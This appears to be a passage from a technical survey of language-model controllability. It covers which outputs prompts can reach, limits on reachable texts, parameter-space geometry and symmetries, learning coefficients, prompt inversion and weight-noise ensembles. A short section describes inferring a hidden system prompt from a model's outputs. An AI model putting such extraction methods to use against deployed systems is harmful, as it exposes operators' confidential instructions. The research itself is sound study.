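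They then chose targets at random from the whole vocabulary, and the success rate fell to 46% for Falcon-7B. Some of the tokens they reached were among those the model had originally ranked least likely, and a few of these needed four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the successes, prompt length was almost unrelated to the target's original rank. A token's low probability after a text is therefore poor evidence that it will stay unlikely after a small addition to that text.

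The other 54% may still be reachable, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. The percentages are therefore lower bounds. The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) contrasts them with upper bounds from theorems about attention. The output layer probably causes few of the failures, since tokens that can never rank first are rare in wide models.

Finding every output that some prompt can produce is probably infeasible. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any reasonably short prompt produces a given answer is NP-complete, even for a single question and a model that always picks the most likely next token. Running the model is a quick way to check a proposed prompt, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses transformers built to make the problem hard,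 so it may often be easier for trained models.

### Longer answers

Results for single tokens don't carry over to long answers, because there are too few short prompts to produce them all. With gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵³ prompts of up to ten tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one answer, so together they can produce at most 10⁵³ of the 10⁵³⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Most of those texts are gibberish, but if ten tokens were plausible at every step, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ plausible texts.

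Sampling changes the count only slightly, because each prompt's output set has at most 1/ε members. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit rises from 10⁵³ to 10⁵⁹. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Meyer and colleagues add that if no prompt can produce an answer under greedy choice, no prompt can give it a probability above one half under plain sampling. If one did, each of the answer's tokens would also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it, and greedy choice would pick them all.

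The limit is much higher if the input can be any list of vectors rather than real tokens. A token from gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary carries less than 18 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 numbers in a 16-bit format can hold 32,768 bits. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens of text from 16 trained vectors. The weights stayed the same, so they must allow far more outputs than short prompts of real tokens can select.

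Meyer and colleagues derived a limit for this case too. If a network can't distinguish values closer together than *s*, and every entry of a vector lies between −*r* and *r*, then *m* vectors of width *d* can produce at most

(1 + 2r/s)^(dm)

different texts under greedy choice. The length at which some texts become unreachable therefore grows in proportion to *m*. They tested this by training between one and five vectors to reproduce passages from books and strings of random tokens. Success was high up to a certain length and then fell sharply. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was greater for passages from books, which the model can partly predict. The simplest form of the limit was about 8 to 20 times higher than the measured growth, depending on the model.

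They also argue that the number of reachable texts stays finite even if prompts can be any length. The argument needs a stronger assumption about precision, but the claim is true without it for a model with a finite window, because such a model has only finitely many prompts. As evidence, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that copying failed abruptly on longer ones. That could be a failure of training rather than a limit on what any prompt can make a model produce.

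Yu and colleagues also prove two theorems about the prompt's relative length. If the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average log-probability per token, because its share of attention shrinks as the answer grows. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, questions of the same length that end in the same token get nearly the same answer. Both theorems hold only beyond some length that depends on the weights, which may be much longer than any real context window.

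Which outputs a prompt can bring out depends heavily on the model's weights. Yu and colleagues cite a transformer, constructed by Qiu and colleagues in 2025, that can carry out any computation if it has the right prompt. Its designers chose the weights for that purpose, and a model trained on ordinary text may not have the same ability.

### Which next-token distributions are hard to obtain

Researchers can also search for a prompt that produces a whole target next-token distribution instead of one top token. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) invented target distributions and looked for five-token prompts that would make GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama 3 models match them. They measured the mismatch with a divergence that is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

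Random targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to match than those with moderate entropy. Among the moderate ones, targets were easier if a few tokens had much higher probabilities than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model, even a different one, were also easier to match than random targets. They remained easier after the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens, so the shape of the distribution matters as well as which tokens are likely. Prompts made of free vectors worked better than prompts made of real tokens, but they too were worse at matching targets with moderate entropy.

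Networks with random weights showed the same pattern, so training didn't cause it. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer design or the softmax but leave the question open. The narrow output layer is a plausible cause. A low-entropy target needs little more than one very high logit, and a high-entropy target needs nearly equal logits. A random target with intermediate entropy needs tens of thousands of specific, unequal logits, which the softmax bottleneck usually rules out.

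Training affects how well models match some targets. When the target was an equal probability for each of 100 nouns, verbs or adjectives, instruction-tuned models matched it less well than their base models did.

### Controlling a property of the text

Most users want an answer with a certain property, such as a formal tone, rather than an exact string. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, therefore defines the output as a measurement of the text. A value of the measurement is controllable if it is reachable from every starting text, and α-controllable if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of them.

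The toolkit samples prompts from a distribution that the user chooses and records which values appear. Suppose there are *N* possible values. A value with a probability of at least *p* is missing from *m* samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that any such value is missing is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the program needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and the theorem also requires at least *N*. For ten values, with *p* and δ both 0.05, that is 104 samples. A second theorem gives the number of starting texts to test. Neither requires any knowledge of the model's weights.

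The guarantee applies only to the chosen kind of prompt. A value that never appears is probably rare under those prompts, but a different kind of prompt might produce it every time.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues prompted three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to write stories with requested formality scores between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model received the requested score, the story's actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The models often overshot the target despite this feedback.

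Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-weight version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average when given no examples and a single turn, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Results varied widely between tasks, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length. All these models are small by current standards, so the failure rates may not apply to leading systems.

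Cheng and colleagues checked that some input could bring out the requested scores, including the extremes of 0 and 1. So the failures also don't show that the weights rule out the missing scores, only that the researchers' requests and feedback weren't a reliable way to get them.

### Reaching any meaningful sentence

An earlier paper, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), is much more optimistic. It argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from segments of text on the internet, whether or not it is true or sensible. The paper's definitions differ from those in the later work in several ways.

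| Work | What counts as an output | Allowed inputs | When an output counts as reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soatto and colleagues, reachability | a complete sentence | a starting token | sampling gives it a positive probability |
| Soatto and colleagues, controllability | a meaningful sentence | a starting token, later extended to partial sentences and turns in a conversation | its probability is close to 1 |
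| Bhargava and colleagues | an exact string, one token in the experiments | any tokens, up to a maximum number | greedy choice writes it |
| Cheng and colleagues | a measured property | prompts from a chosen distribution | it appears with at least a chosen probability |

Because of the softmax, even an untrained network has reachability in the first row's sense. The formal definition of "well-trained" adds little, because it requires only that every sentence above some probability θ be meaningful. It doesn't require every meaningful sentence to be likely, which would be impossible for any model from one starting point.

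Controllability is a much stronger claim, but Soatto and colleagues reach it by assuming that for every meaningful text there is another meaningful text that leads the model to it, which is close to what they want to show. Their sufficient condition is also hard to meet. Whatever the surrounding text, changing one input token must be able to bring out every possible next token, with exactly one choice of input token for each. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition, given that prompts of up to ten tokens brought out fewer than half of the random targets for Falcon-7B.

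Soatto and colleagues also exclude gibberish prompts, because a model's training gives no basis for predicting its response to them. Bhargava and colleagues allow such prompts and object that excluding them makes the theory hard to apply. Because of these differences, a model can be controllable in one sense and not in another. For example, it might produce every level of formality on request, even though no ten-token prompt could make it write one particular formal letter.

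## How the space of weight settings maps onto behaviours

Changing a language model's weights changes its transition matrix, while changing the prompt only selects a different row of that matrix. The parametrization map takes each weight setting to the function it produces, which for a language model is this matrix. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi et al., 2025) defines the neuromanifold as the image of this map, which is the set of all functions that the weight settings can produce.

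In the one-weight version of the lake example, the neuromanifold is a curve through the space of possible distributions over three tokens, and each point on the curve comes from exactly one value of *w*. In larger networks, many weight settings usually produce the same function.

### Two weights and one slope

The smallest network with this property has two weights and computes

f(x) = abx

A network that multiplies its input *x* by two weights, *a* and *b*, computes the function *abx*. Its parameter space is the plane of settings (*a*, *b*), and its neuromanifold, the set of functions it can compute, is the line of possible slopes *ab*. The settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give 6*x*. Mathematicians call the set of all settings that give the same function a fibre of the map from settings to functions. Each fibre here is a hyperbola, except that the fibre for slope zero consists of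 the two axes. No setting gives *x*², *x* + 1 or any other function that isn't a constant multiple of *x*.

Two settings in the same fibre behave alike but can respond differently to training. A small gradient step changes the slope in proportion to a² + b², which is 37 at (1, 6) and 13 at (2, 3). The sum is zero at the origin, so training can't start from there. This can't be seen from the function alone, because a slope of zero is an ordinary point on the line of slopes. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, stress that a degenerate point of the map and a corner or crossing in the neuromanifold can each occur without the other.

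### Symmetries of real networks

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to a network's weights that leave its function exactly the same. One is to swap two neurons in a layer along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷, all giving the same function. Another is to double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, which works if the neuron's output doubles whenever its input doubles. A third is Kadav and colleagues' shift, which adds the same list of numbers to every row of the output table *W*.

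Attention layers have a larger symmetry. The layer computes each score as the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged. If each query has 64 numbers, that matrix has 4,096 entries, all of which can vary without affecting the output.

Many current models have less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that the rotation stops most matrices from cancelling. Only matrices that commute with every rotation still work, and when queries and keys have 64 numbers each, such a matrix has 64 free entries rather than 4,096. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists rescalings that survive in models built like Meta's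 Llama, such as multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant. These symmetries hold only in exact arithmetic, because rescaling by a number such as 3 can change the rounding.

Models with the same behaviour also resemble each other internally. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) converts the final hidden states of one such model into those of another, provided neither is degenerate in certain ways.

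### How much of function space a network covers

A large architecture can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible functions from prompts to outputs. With gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ prompts of two tokens, and about 10^(2.1 × 10¹¹) possible tables that list one greedy next-token choice for each prompt. A model with 21 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 10^(1.0 × 10¹¹) settings. Even if every setting gave a different table, the architecture could produce fewer than one in 10^(10¹¹) of the possible tables for two-token prompts alone.

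For simple networks, mathematicians can describe the neuromanifold exactly. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, studied attention without the softmax, which makes the output a polynomial in the weights and the input. One example is a layer with ten weights that reads two tokens of two numbers each. Its outputs are cubic functions, which form a 40-dimensional space, but the layer covers only a five-dimensional part of it. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (2025) describes the shape of that part. The part lies in a six-dimensional subspace, where each function corresponds to a pair of quadratic polynomials. The layer can produce only functions whose two polynomials share a linear factor.

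The dimension of the neuromanifold measures a model's real freedom better than the number of weights does. A single layer of this kind with *d* × *d* matrices has 3d² weights and a dimension of 2d² − 1, so it has about 50% more weights than dimensions. For *l* layers, the figures are 3ld² and (l + 1)d² − l, and the ratio approaches three as layers are added. (Henry and colleagues give 50% for deep networks too, but they count only half the weights that their own definition implies.)

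Some architectures are less redundant. Shahverdi and colleagues studied attention-free networks whose neurons apply a typical polynomial of very high degree. Almost every function in such a network's neuromanifold comes from only finitely many weight settings, so the neuromanifold has as many dimensions as the network has weights.

A low-dimensional set could in principle pass close to every function, as a long enough thread can pass close to every point in a box. For polynomial models, Marchetti and colleagues cite a limit on this. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a bounded neuromanifold has a logarithm that grows at most in proportion to

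m log(D/ε)

plus a constant, where *m* is the dimension and *D* is the degree, a measure of how sharply the set curves. A set with a small dimension therefore comes close to most functions only if its degree is enormous.

### Recovering the weights from the function

Henry and colleagues conjectured that ordinary softmax attention has no redundancy beyond the symmetries that cancel between matrices. If so, the function almost always determines the "effective" weights, which are the matrix products left after those cancellations. They proved this for one layer and checked it numerically for two. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved it for softmax attention of any depth.

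In the proof, the network receives nearly identical tokens. With two tokens *m* + εz and *m* − εz, the first layer shifts their average by order ε² and shrinks the gap between them to order ε³. The second layer receives this smaller gap, so it shifts the average by order ε⁶, and the third shifts it by order ε¹⁸. Each layer's effect first appears at a different power of ε. Once the first layer is known, subtracting its exact contribution reveals the second layer's effect, and so on.

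This works in exact arithmetic but is almost useless as a measurement, because at ε = 0.1 the third layer's effect is around 10⁻¹⁸, too small to register in double precision beside a number near 1. Konda also examined a three-layer network with 96 weights, in which all the query and key weights were close to zero. Exactly 44 independent directions in parameter space had no effect on the outputs. The other 52 did, but a standard double-precision calculation found only 40 of them. A test that detects no change in the output may therefore have found either a true symmetry or an effect too weak to measure.

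Little of this exact theory covers transformers of practical size. Konda's theorem assumes one attention head per layer, no mask to hide later tokens, no feed-forward layers and no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Standard language models break all four assumptions. Skip connections can stop the gap between tokens from shrinking, so the effects of deep layers may be much easier to detect in real models. The symmetries still apply to these models and give a minimum for how many settings share a function, but the exact formulas for the dimension no longer hold.

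### The volume of nearly-as-good weights

Exact equality is a strict test, and training only needs weights that predict the data well. One can therefore ask how much of parameter space lies within a tolerance ε of the lowest loss, where the loss is the average penalty on the data. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how fast this volume shrinks as ε falls. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the formula for the volume near a given minimum:

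V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and *m* is a whole number that has much less effect. For an ordinary minimum, where the loss rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl, λ is half the number of weights. A smaller λ means more of the nearby weight settings have nearly as low a loss.

The network f(x) = abx shows the difference. Suppose that the right slope is zero and that the loss is the squared error in the slope, (ab)². A setting is within the tolerance if |ab| < √ε. If *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, the share of the square that qualifies is

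√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so the volume goes as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), with λ = ½ and *m* = 2. An ordinary minimum with two weights, such as the loss a² + b², has a volume proportional to ε. The table gives the share of the square within the tolerance for both, and for a right slope of 0.25, where the good settings form a hyperbola.

| Tolerance ε | Ordinary minimum | Right slope 0.25 | Right slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
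| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.141 | 0.330 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.0139 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0014 | 0.0079 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the first column also falls by a factor of 100, and the second falls by a factor of 10. The third falls by a factor of only about 6 the first time and about 7 the second, because the region widens where the two lines cross.

The coefficient matters most in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every weight setting given *n* examples. The preferred regions have a low value of

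n × loss + λ ln n

to a first approximation. With a million examples, lowering λ by 10 is worth as much as a total penalty of 138 over all the examples. Training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian, so this is only a guide to which settings it favours.

*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) connects the coefficient to simplicity. It studies networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. For high enough powers, the weight settings where small changes can alter the network's function in fewer independent ways than usual are exactly those where some neuron is inactive or duplicates another, so a smaller network could compute the same function. But for networks with three layers of weights and up to ten neurons in a layer, the theorem requires a power above 72,900, and nobody builds language models with neurons like that.

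In a network with millions of weights, researchers can't measure the volume directly. Instead, they run a random walk that starts at the trained weights, tends to stay where the loss is low, and is pulled back towards the start. They estimate λ by multiplying the average rise in loss along the walk by a constant. This works because each direction in which the loss rises like w² adds ½ to the result, while a flatter direction in which it rises like w⁴ adds only ¼.

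### Susceptibilities and rare patterns

A single number for a whole network says little about its behaviour. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used the same random walk to measure how individual parts of a model respond to particular patterns in text. The susceptibility of a part *C* to a token *y* after a text *x* is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the average loss when only the weights in *C* vary, ℓ is the penalty on that one token, and *L* is the average penalty. After standardisation, a negative value suggests that *C* helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against it.

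Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, to check whether the measurements would reveal the heads already known to handle induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. The measurements did separate these heads from the others. Some heads had positive susceptibilities on repeated phrases such as "Prior Art", so they seem to suppress the repetition. The susceptibilities were only weakly correlated with the penalties on the tokens and with the effect of deleting a head, so they don't just duplicate those easier measurements.

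In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They measured 780,000 tokens in context and grouped those with similar susceptibilities, which gave 510 clusters that they could interpret. The susceptibilities distinguish a full stop used as a decimal point from one that ends a sentence, and a slash that means division from one in a date. Half of the clusters matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is good evidence that the clusters aren't an accident of one small model, although leading systems are far larger than any of these models.

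Both measures probably miss rare patterns, such as an output that appears once in a billion answers. Chen and Murfet break the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns ordered by strength, and prove under certain assumptions that estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below some threshold. The random walk follows the gradient of the loss, and a weak pattern contributes almost nothing to that gradient. The estimate therefore describes the loss for a simplified version of the data that contains only the stronger patterns. Lowering the temperature of the walk can make the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns, up to a point. Gordon and colleagues note a related limit on susceptibilities: two tokens get similar values if they differ only in a pattern that the model doesn't respond to.

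### Different prompts give different hidden states

The parametrization map sends many weight settings to the same function. Once the weights are fixed, however, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the final hidden state at the last token. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous random distribution and training takes any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1 every prompt that fits in the context window has its own hidden state.

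The proof relies on a transformer's usual components being analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes each one near any given point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

1. Take two prompts and let *h* be the squared distance between their hidden states, as a function of the weights. This function is analytic.
2. Find one setting where *h* isn't zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can simply pass that token's embedding through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can attend to that position and copy what it finds there. So *h* is zero only on a set with no volume, and random initial weights miss that set.
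3. Show that a gradient step can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, except from starting points that themselves have no volume. Training therefore doesn't move the weights into the bad set.

A context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weight settings that give at least one pair the same hidden state still have no volume. To illustrate with one pair, suppose two prompts had hidden states *w* and *w*². These would be equal only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, and a random real number has zero probability of being either.

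Someone can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also requires every component to be analytic, so as stated it doesn't cover models that route each token to a few experts, because the routing switches abruptly.

With finite precision, different prompts are no longer guaranteed to produce different hidden states. A computer can represent only finitely many weight settings, and a set with zero volume can contain some of them. Some long prompts must share a hidden state, because a hidden state of 2,880 numbers in a 16-bit format has at most about 10¹³⁸⁷¹ values, and gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary allows more prompts than that at any length from 2,616 tokens up.

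Collisions nevertheless seem extremely rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. They then added every possible token to each of the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Rounding the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits didn't create collisions either, and it increased the smallest distance between final hidden states by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

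Given the hidden states at every position, one can recover the prompt by trying tokens at the first position until one reproduces the state there, then moving to the second, and so on. With gradients guiding the search, this method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to output distributions, so that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities. With unlimited data, a model's answers would therefore identify the system prompt behind them. In one test, Hu and colleagues had a model continue lists of numbers under a system prompt about loving a certain animal. Their search, using only the numbers, found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

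Different distributions can lead to the same answer. Two paraphrases of a question almost surely give slightly different probabilities, but greedy decoding may produce the same text for both. Injectivity therefore doesn't increase the number of texts a model can produce.

### Comparing models by their probabilities

Because of the symmetries, the distance between two weight settings is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Swapping two neurons can move the weights a long way without changing any output, and models with different architectures don't share a parameter space. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead compares models by the log-probability each gives to every response in a fixed set of *N* prompt-response pairs, given its prompt. Each model is then represented by a list of *N* numbers,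 whatever its architecture, and no model has to generate any text.

After subtracting each list's own average, the distance between two lists approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖ξᵢ − ξⱼ‖² / 2N

where ξᵢ is the adjusted list for model *i*. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the responses. The one-weight lake model shows why this matters. Between *w* = 1 and *w* = 1.1, the true divergence is 0.00206 and the approximation gives 0.00212, if the responses come from the first model. Between *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, the true value is 1.15 and the approximation gives 0.85.

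Oyama and colleagues mapped 552 public models in this way. Models from the same family, such as Qwen, Mistral or Llama, formed coherent regions, and neighbours on the map tended to have similar benchmark scores. The map covers only the chosen responses, so two models in the same place could still differ on other outputs, including rare, dangerous ones.

Changing the prompt also moves a model on the map, because the model then gives the same responses different probabilities. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, repeated every prompt twice, and then did both. Each change moved the models in a fairly consistent direction, and the combined shift was close to the sum of the separate shifts. They used this sum to approximate the effect of the combined change without running the models on it.

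## What small changes to the weights do to the outputs

A small change to a trained model's weights doesn't change which outputs are possible under unrestricted sampling, but it can raise an answer's probability above a threshold ε or change which answer greedy decoding picks. In 2026, researchers disagreed about why such changes so often seem to improve a model, and whether the better answers were already likely under the original weights.

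### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained model and measured how often its score on a test rose. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If s(θ) is the score at weights θ and η is the list of random changes, the solution density is

δ(m) = P( s(θ + η) ≥ s(θ) + m )

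which is the probability that the noise raises the score by at least *m*.

Gan and Isola measured this density at σ = 0.005 for post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. It rose with model size at every margin they tried. At a margin of zero, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. They conclude that good weight settings are rare near a small model and common near a large one.

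The figures for a margin of zero are less surprising than they look. Suppose the score in the one-weight lake model is the probability of "cold", which is 0.665 at *w* = 1. Any increase in *w* raises this probability, so half of all random changes improve the score, however small they are. About half also improve the score of any other model that isn't at a peak for the task, if the noise is small enough. A density of 64% therefore mainly shows that a large model can tolerate noise that ruins a small one. Positive margins are more informative. For the probability of "cold" to rise by 0.05, *w* has to rise by about 0.19, which happens 3% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 17% of the time at σ = 0.2.

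The changes that help with "cold" also make the end marker less likely. Gan and Isola found something similar in the Qwen2.5 models, where noise that helped with one task often hurt another. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two different tasks)

*D* is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, which the researchers take as evidence that the copies are specialists. Two other causes could contribute. In a small model, noise that garbles a copy's text lowers its scores on every task, which keeps *D* low. In a large model that the noise barely affects, the differences between copies may be mostly luck, which varies independently from task to task and so raises *D*.

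They also reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal. They trained one version on a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other shapes, trained another only on straight lines, and left a third untrained. They then made 1,000 copies of each, randomly changed the weights of every copy at σ = 0.002, and had the copies continue a straight line. The untrained network's continuations hardly changed and were all poor. The network trained on lines was already almost perfect. Only the network trained on the mixture produced many different continuations, which followed the kinds of shape in its training data. Picking its best copies improved the fit.

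This suggests that varied training data produces the thicket, and that the noise selects among patterns the network has already learned. However, the network outputs a single value at each step without sampling, so noise in its weights is the only source of variety in its outputs. A language model can also vary its answers by sampling.

### Selecting copies and voting

Gan and Isola based a training method called RandOpt on this observation. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with σ at 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, scores each on 200 examples, and keeps the best 50. For a new question, each of the 50 generates an answer with greedy decoding, and RandOpt returns the most common one. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) contrasts this with evolution strategies, an older method that starts from similar noisy copies but combines all their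 scores into one update to the original weights.

With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, but it voted over 50 answers per question, while the reinforcement-learning models used one. Much of the gain comes from the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) also lists results for the single best copy. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved.

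| Model | Original weights | Best single copy | Vote of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 |

A vote among the copies can be right even if every copy is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose 40% of the copies answer a question correctly, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers. Of 50 votes, the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong one gets two or three, so the vote is almost always right.

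Some of the gains also come from formatting rather than skill. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, where the vote reached 86.7%. For 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right number but written it in a format the checker rejected. For another 12.3%, the vote corrected a wrong answer. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the improvement. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and write of "format thickets" alongside "reasoning thickets", since they count any copy that does well on the benchmark as an expert.

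### A frozen model with biased logits

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran the released code and obtained similar gains, so the dispute is about what causes the gains. They first restricted the noise to part of the network. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding noise to the whole network raised the Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the first layer produced at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose.

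They then left all the weights alone and added a random bias to the logits:

z′ = z + σb

Here *b* is a list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each member of the group has its own list, which stays the same at every step and for every question. As in RandOpt, the members use greedy decoding, and the 50 that do best on a set of examples stay in the group and vote.

In the lake example, suppose one member's biases are −0.4 for "cold", 0.9 for "very" and 0.1 for the end marker. The first logits change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.6, 1.9 and 0.1, so the member picks "very". After "very", the logits for the same three tokens become 2.6, 1.9 and 0.1, so it picks "cold". This member always answers "very cold", which plain sampling gives 21% of the time. The same bias will also make it favour "very" after every other prompt.

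On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the biased logits raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 candidates. With weight noise, accuracy reached 74.7% with 1,000 candidates and 80.7% with 5,000. The gap at 1,000 was about 20 of the 300 test problems. It shrank when Dufour and colleagues repeated the tests more carefully, with the original prompts and answer checkers, a lower limit on answer length, and 5,000 candidates for each method. The table gives some of the percentages, with a vote over 50 ordinary samples at temperature 0.7 for comparison.

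| Model and test | Original, greedy | Weight noise, vote | Logit bias, vote | Ordinary samples, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, code problems (MBPP) | 50.0 | 52.1 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | 29.0 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 43.0 |

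The two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit bias was better in three of the others and worse in three, so it is fair to call the two methods equally good on these tests.

On a chemistry task that required sorting reactions into ten types, weight noise and the logit bias each raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 6.3% to 31.9%. Always naming the most common type also scores exactly 31.9%, so neither method made the model better at the chemistry.

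The last column of the table is the most direct evidence about the original weights. On 92.0% of the Countdown problems, the right answer won a vote among samples from the unchanged OLMo model, so it was already among the most likely answers. Greedy decoding often missed it, but voting recovered it with almost any source of variety in the samples. In this case, the noise made existing answers easier to find and didn't have to add new ones.

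Gan and Isola had tried such a vote on the same model and task and reported only 66.8%, which is probably too low. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, they reported that the vote solved 30.8% of problems, but that at least one of 50 samples was right on only 19.5%. A vote can't pick a right answer that no sample contains, so either the two baselines used different settings or one of the numbers is wrong.

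Ordinary sampling did worse than both kinds of noise for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. A fixed bias that helps on the 200 examples may also help on new questions. Sampling draws fresh noise every time, and they prove that selecting among past draws then doesn't help. But fixed noise can also do harm. Suppose the right answer is "A B" and the right token's logit is 0.4 higher than the wrong one's at each step. Fresh noise at temperature 1 gives "A B" 36% of the time. Reusing the first step's noise at the second lowers this to 20%, because a bias towards A at the first step also favours A at the second, where B is right.

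The selected copies also showed little sign of special skill. The best copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the Countdown examples used to select it but only 2.4 points on others. This is a much smaller improvement than Zhang and colleagues report for the best copy. On 200 examples, luck alone can give a score near 67% a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, so the best of several thousand equally good copies could easily score 10 points above average.

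### Why weight noise acts like a logit shift

The weights affect the text only through the logits, so any change to the weights that changes the text must do so by changing them. Dufour and colleagues make a more specific claim. If the noise is small, the logits change almost in proportion to it:

z(θ + η) ≈ z(θ) + Jη

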